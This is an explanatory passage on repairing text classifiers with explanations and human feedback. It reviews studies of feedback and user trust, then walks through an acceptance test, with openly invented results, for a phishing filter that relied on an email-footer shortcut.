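In their 2021 survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed 15 studies that used explanations and human feedback to repair language models. Seven studies recruited selected participants, three used crowdsourcing, and four simulated the feedback. One didn't report where its feedback came from. Seven collected feedback on words or word scores and six on labels, and some collected both. Others asked about rules, features inside the model or the relevance of training examples.

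The repairs often helped, but the faults tended to be easy to fix, such as stray punctuation that a simple cleaning step could have removed. Gains were small when the model was already reasonably good. Only two of the studies used pretrained language models such as BERT, and none tested which way of using the feedback works best for each task.

People usually wanted to do more than correct labels, but they tended to comment on the few words that surprised them most and were poor at setting exact weights. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend combining feedback from several people. They also consider it safer to ask developers or domain experts than end users, because seeing a faulty model's explanations can reduce users' trust. Evidence was contradictory on whether giving feedback restores that trust or lowers it further.

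More recent studies have looked at the people giving the feedback. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, asked 713 people to correct boxes supposedly drawn by a classifier around faces in blurred photos. The corrections were generally good, and it made little difference whether most of the classifier's errors came early or late. These findings may not carry over to emails, because people can reasonably disagree about which words matter in an email, whereas a face has a definite location.

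In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. In one experiment, 144 people each reviewed three rounds of 15 passages. Some gave no feedback that would change the classifier, some corrected categories and rated the highlighted words, and some also chose better words. Those who gave feedback waited 45 seconds between rounds while the classifier supposedly learned from it.

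The classifier never changed, and it was right 80% of the time in every round. Participants still thought it became more accurate with each round, including those who had no reason to expect an update. In a similar experiment with images, people thought an unchanging classifier was getting worse. A developer therefore can't rely on users' impressions to tell whether a repair worked.

### An acceptance test

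The test should use emails that were not used in the repair, and the developer should set the pass marks before seeing the results. For the footer filter, these might be at least 90% accuracy in every group, a loss of no more than 1 percentage point in ordinary accuracy, and an average change of less than 0.05 in the phishing score when only the footer changes.

A test set with the same proportions as the training data would have only 10 phishing emails with the footer in every 2,000. The developer therefore builds a set with 200 emails in each group, adding the footer to some phishing emails. Here are invented results for the original filter and two attempted repairs.

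| Test | Original | Attribution penalty | Retrained on each email with and without the footer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary mix of emails | 96.7% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Safe, with footer | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Safe, without footer | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| Phishing, with footer | 20% | 26% | 93% |
| Phishing, without footer | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Accuracy with footer absent | 84% | 86% | 96% |
| Accuracy with footer reversed | 45% | 50% | 94% |
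| Footer's attribution score | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Rise in phishing score when the footer is deleted from phishing emails | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Fall in phishing score when "Dear colleague" is added to phishing emails | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

"Footer absent" averages the two groups without the footer. "Footer reversed" averages the two groups where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, namely safe emails without the footer and phishing emails with it.

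Both repairs look equally good on the ordinary mix of emails, and both have reduced the footer's attribution score to almost nothing. But the developer should reject the penalised filter, because it still misses 74% of phishing emails with the footer, and deleting the footer still raises its phishing score by 0.55. With only 200 emails per group, its small gains over the original filter could be due to chance.

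The retrained filter passes the accuracy and footer tests. The developer should also try a reworded footer and some real phishing emails that copied it, in case the filter has only learned to ignore the exact text used in training.

The last row comes from checking whether the new filter relies on another shortcut in place of the footer. The developer explains a few hundred of the new filter's predictions, lists words that have risen in the ranking, and tests each one by adding it to emails or deleting it from them. The retrained filter now treats "Dear colleague", which opens many of the company's own notices, as a sign of safety, but a criminal could copy that phrase as easily as the footer.

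The retrained filter therefore isn't ready to use either. The developer can add copies of emails from both categories, each with and without the greeting, then retrain the filter and rerun every test. After several rounds, the repairs may be tailored to the test emails, so the developer should reserve another balanced set for testing the final version.
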